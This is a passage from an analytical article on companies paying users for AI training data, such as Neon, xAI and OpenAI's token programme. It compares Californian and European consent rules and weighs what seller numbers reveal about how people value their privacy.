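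The limit may not apply to every payment. The law firm BCLP argues that the statute restricts price differences but does not directly prohibit other incentives worth more than the data. If so, a company could pay more to attract privacy-sensitive people, provided the payment wasn't a way to punish people for exercising their rights.

### Europe asks whether consent is free

Under the GDPR, if a company that pays users for their data relies on consent, each user must give it freely and be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses of her data unlawful, but the company has to stop relying on her consent from then on. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board accepted that some incentives are compatible with free consent, but the company must prove that the one it offers is.

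An irrevocable licence like Neon's, or a refusal to let teams leave like xAI's, would be hard to combine with these rules if it covered personal data and rested on consent. A large upfront payment puts the company at risk instead, because Mara could take €69 in January and withdraw her consent in February. Small regular payments avoid this. OpenAI, for example, gives organisations tokens each day and stops when they stop sharing, so neither side owes the other anything.

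In an April 2024 opinion, the Board examined "consent or pay", in which a platform has people choose between accepting advertising based on their behaviour and paying a fee. It concluded that large online platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if these are the only two options, and that they should consider adding a free version without that kind of advertising. The Board didn't set a maximum fee, but asked companies to judge case by case whether a fee is appropriate and whether its size would pressure people into consenting.

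The opinion is about advertising on large platforms, so it doesn't settle what a chatbot company may do, but its reasoning could apply to a company that offered only a free version that trains on users' chats and a paid version that doesn't. A free version with a setting to turn off training would be safer, and SpaceXSI has such a setting in its consumer app. Different rules would apply to a company that relies on legitimate interest instead of consent.

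European and Californian regulators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same fee. Suppose a service is free for people who share their chats and costs €5 a month for everyone else. A Californian regulator would ask whether the chats are worth about €5 a month to the company, while a European one would ask whether someone with little money can really refuse to share them. If the chats were worth €50 a month, California's rule would permit a much larger fee, although many users could not realistically refuse to share their chats at that price.

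The gift card experiment suggests that more customers would share their data if the company made sharing the default and described the €5 as a fee for refusing rather than a discount for sharing.

### How the offers differ from the models

Most of these prices are uniform within broad groups, as Han and colleagues assume. Neon paid everyone the same two rates, and xAI gave every eligible team the same credit. OpenAI distinguishes between usage tiers, and not every organisation qualifies. Unlike the auctions, none of these programmes asks people to state the lowest price they would accept. Neon's published rates also didn't depend on how private a call was.

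The companies also don't raise their prices in rounds. OpenAI's maximum has stayed the same for almost two years, and xAI apparently closed its programme instead of raising its offer. Users would have lost nothing by selling early, and any who waited for better terms from xAI would have missed the credits.

Every programme in the first table eventually stops paying for extra data. The logarithmic model predicts that users need a higher price for each further record, so a company that wanted more data from the same people would have to keep raising the price. These limits on payment may mean that the companies gain little from more data from each person. They also control costs and make fraud less profitable. A fixed package at a fixed price is closer to the all-or-nothing offers that suit people who lose the most privacy with their first records.

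None of the four offers includes an estimate of how much a seller's data improves a model. OpenAI comes closest to appealing to an interest in accuracy. It explains that developers have limited ways of adapting its models to their needs, and presents sharing data as a way to help improve them. But it gives no figures, so a developer can't tell whether sharing another million tokens would make any difference to her. Neon's users may never use the models their calls help to train. For them, θ is probably close to zero, and the simple version of the model, with only privacy and payment, fits better.

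### What the number of sellers can reveal

Neon is the easiest case to examine because outsiders publish estimates of its use. MWM's *Neon* counts more than 557,000 downloads, and AppGoblin's *Neon* estimated about 65,300 monthly active users in February 2026, or roughly one for every nine downloads. Some people may have left because they disliked selling their calls, and others because they had nobody to call, couldn't get paid during the shutdown or had installed the app out of curiosity.

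The app's recovery after the leak also doesn't clearly show whether people mind having their calls exposed. Kiam says the relaunched app climbed to third place in Apple's App Store and attributes this to the company's openness with users. But Neon's first message didn't tell users what had happened, so many may have come back without knowing the risk. New users may also have replaced the old ones, and a download ranking includes both.

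Payment changes what people supply. Malwarebytes quotes a commenter who planned to talk with a friend about invented situations for an hour a day, at $18 an hour each. Suppose the friends value their time at $15 an hour and lose no privacy. Suppose also that Mara talks to her sister every week anyway, but would lose $25 worth of privacy by selling an hour of those calls. At $18 an hour, the buyer would get the friends' invented calls but not Mara's real ones. Neon prohibits long silences, playing recordings and one-sided monologues, but two people improvising would be much harder to detect.

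A sale at 30 cents a minute shows only that the seller expected to gain from it. If she would have made the call anyway, she thought her privacy loss was below 30 cents a minute. If she made it for the money, the price also had to cover her time, and her privacy loss may have been close to zero. Either way, she could weigh only the risks she knew about, and few sellers could have known that the app was open to intruders.

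Data on refusals would be more informative, but companies have little reason to publish it. Neon reports hours and payments but not how many people read the terms and declined. Nobody outside a company can calculate what share of people accepted an offer without knowing how many saw it. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI a score of zero for disclosing how it compensates the sources of its licensed data.

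OpenAI could learn more about the effect of payment from its own records. An eligible organisation gets four times as many free tokens as soon as it moves from usage tier 2 to tier 3. If organisations just above the boundary share their traffic much more often than those just below it, the larger payment is a likely reason. Moving up a tier can bring other benefits too, and the comparison would apply only to organisations near the boundary. But it would separate the effect of payment from those of trust and defaults far better than a count of everyone who joined.
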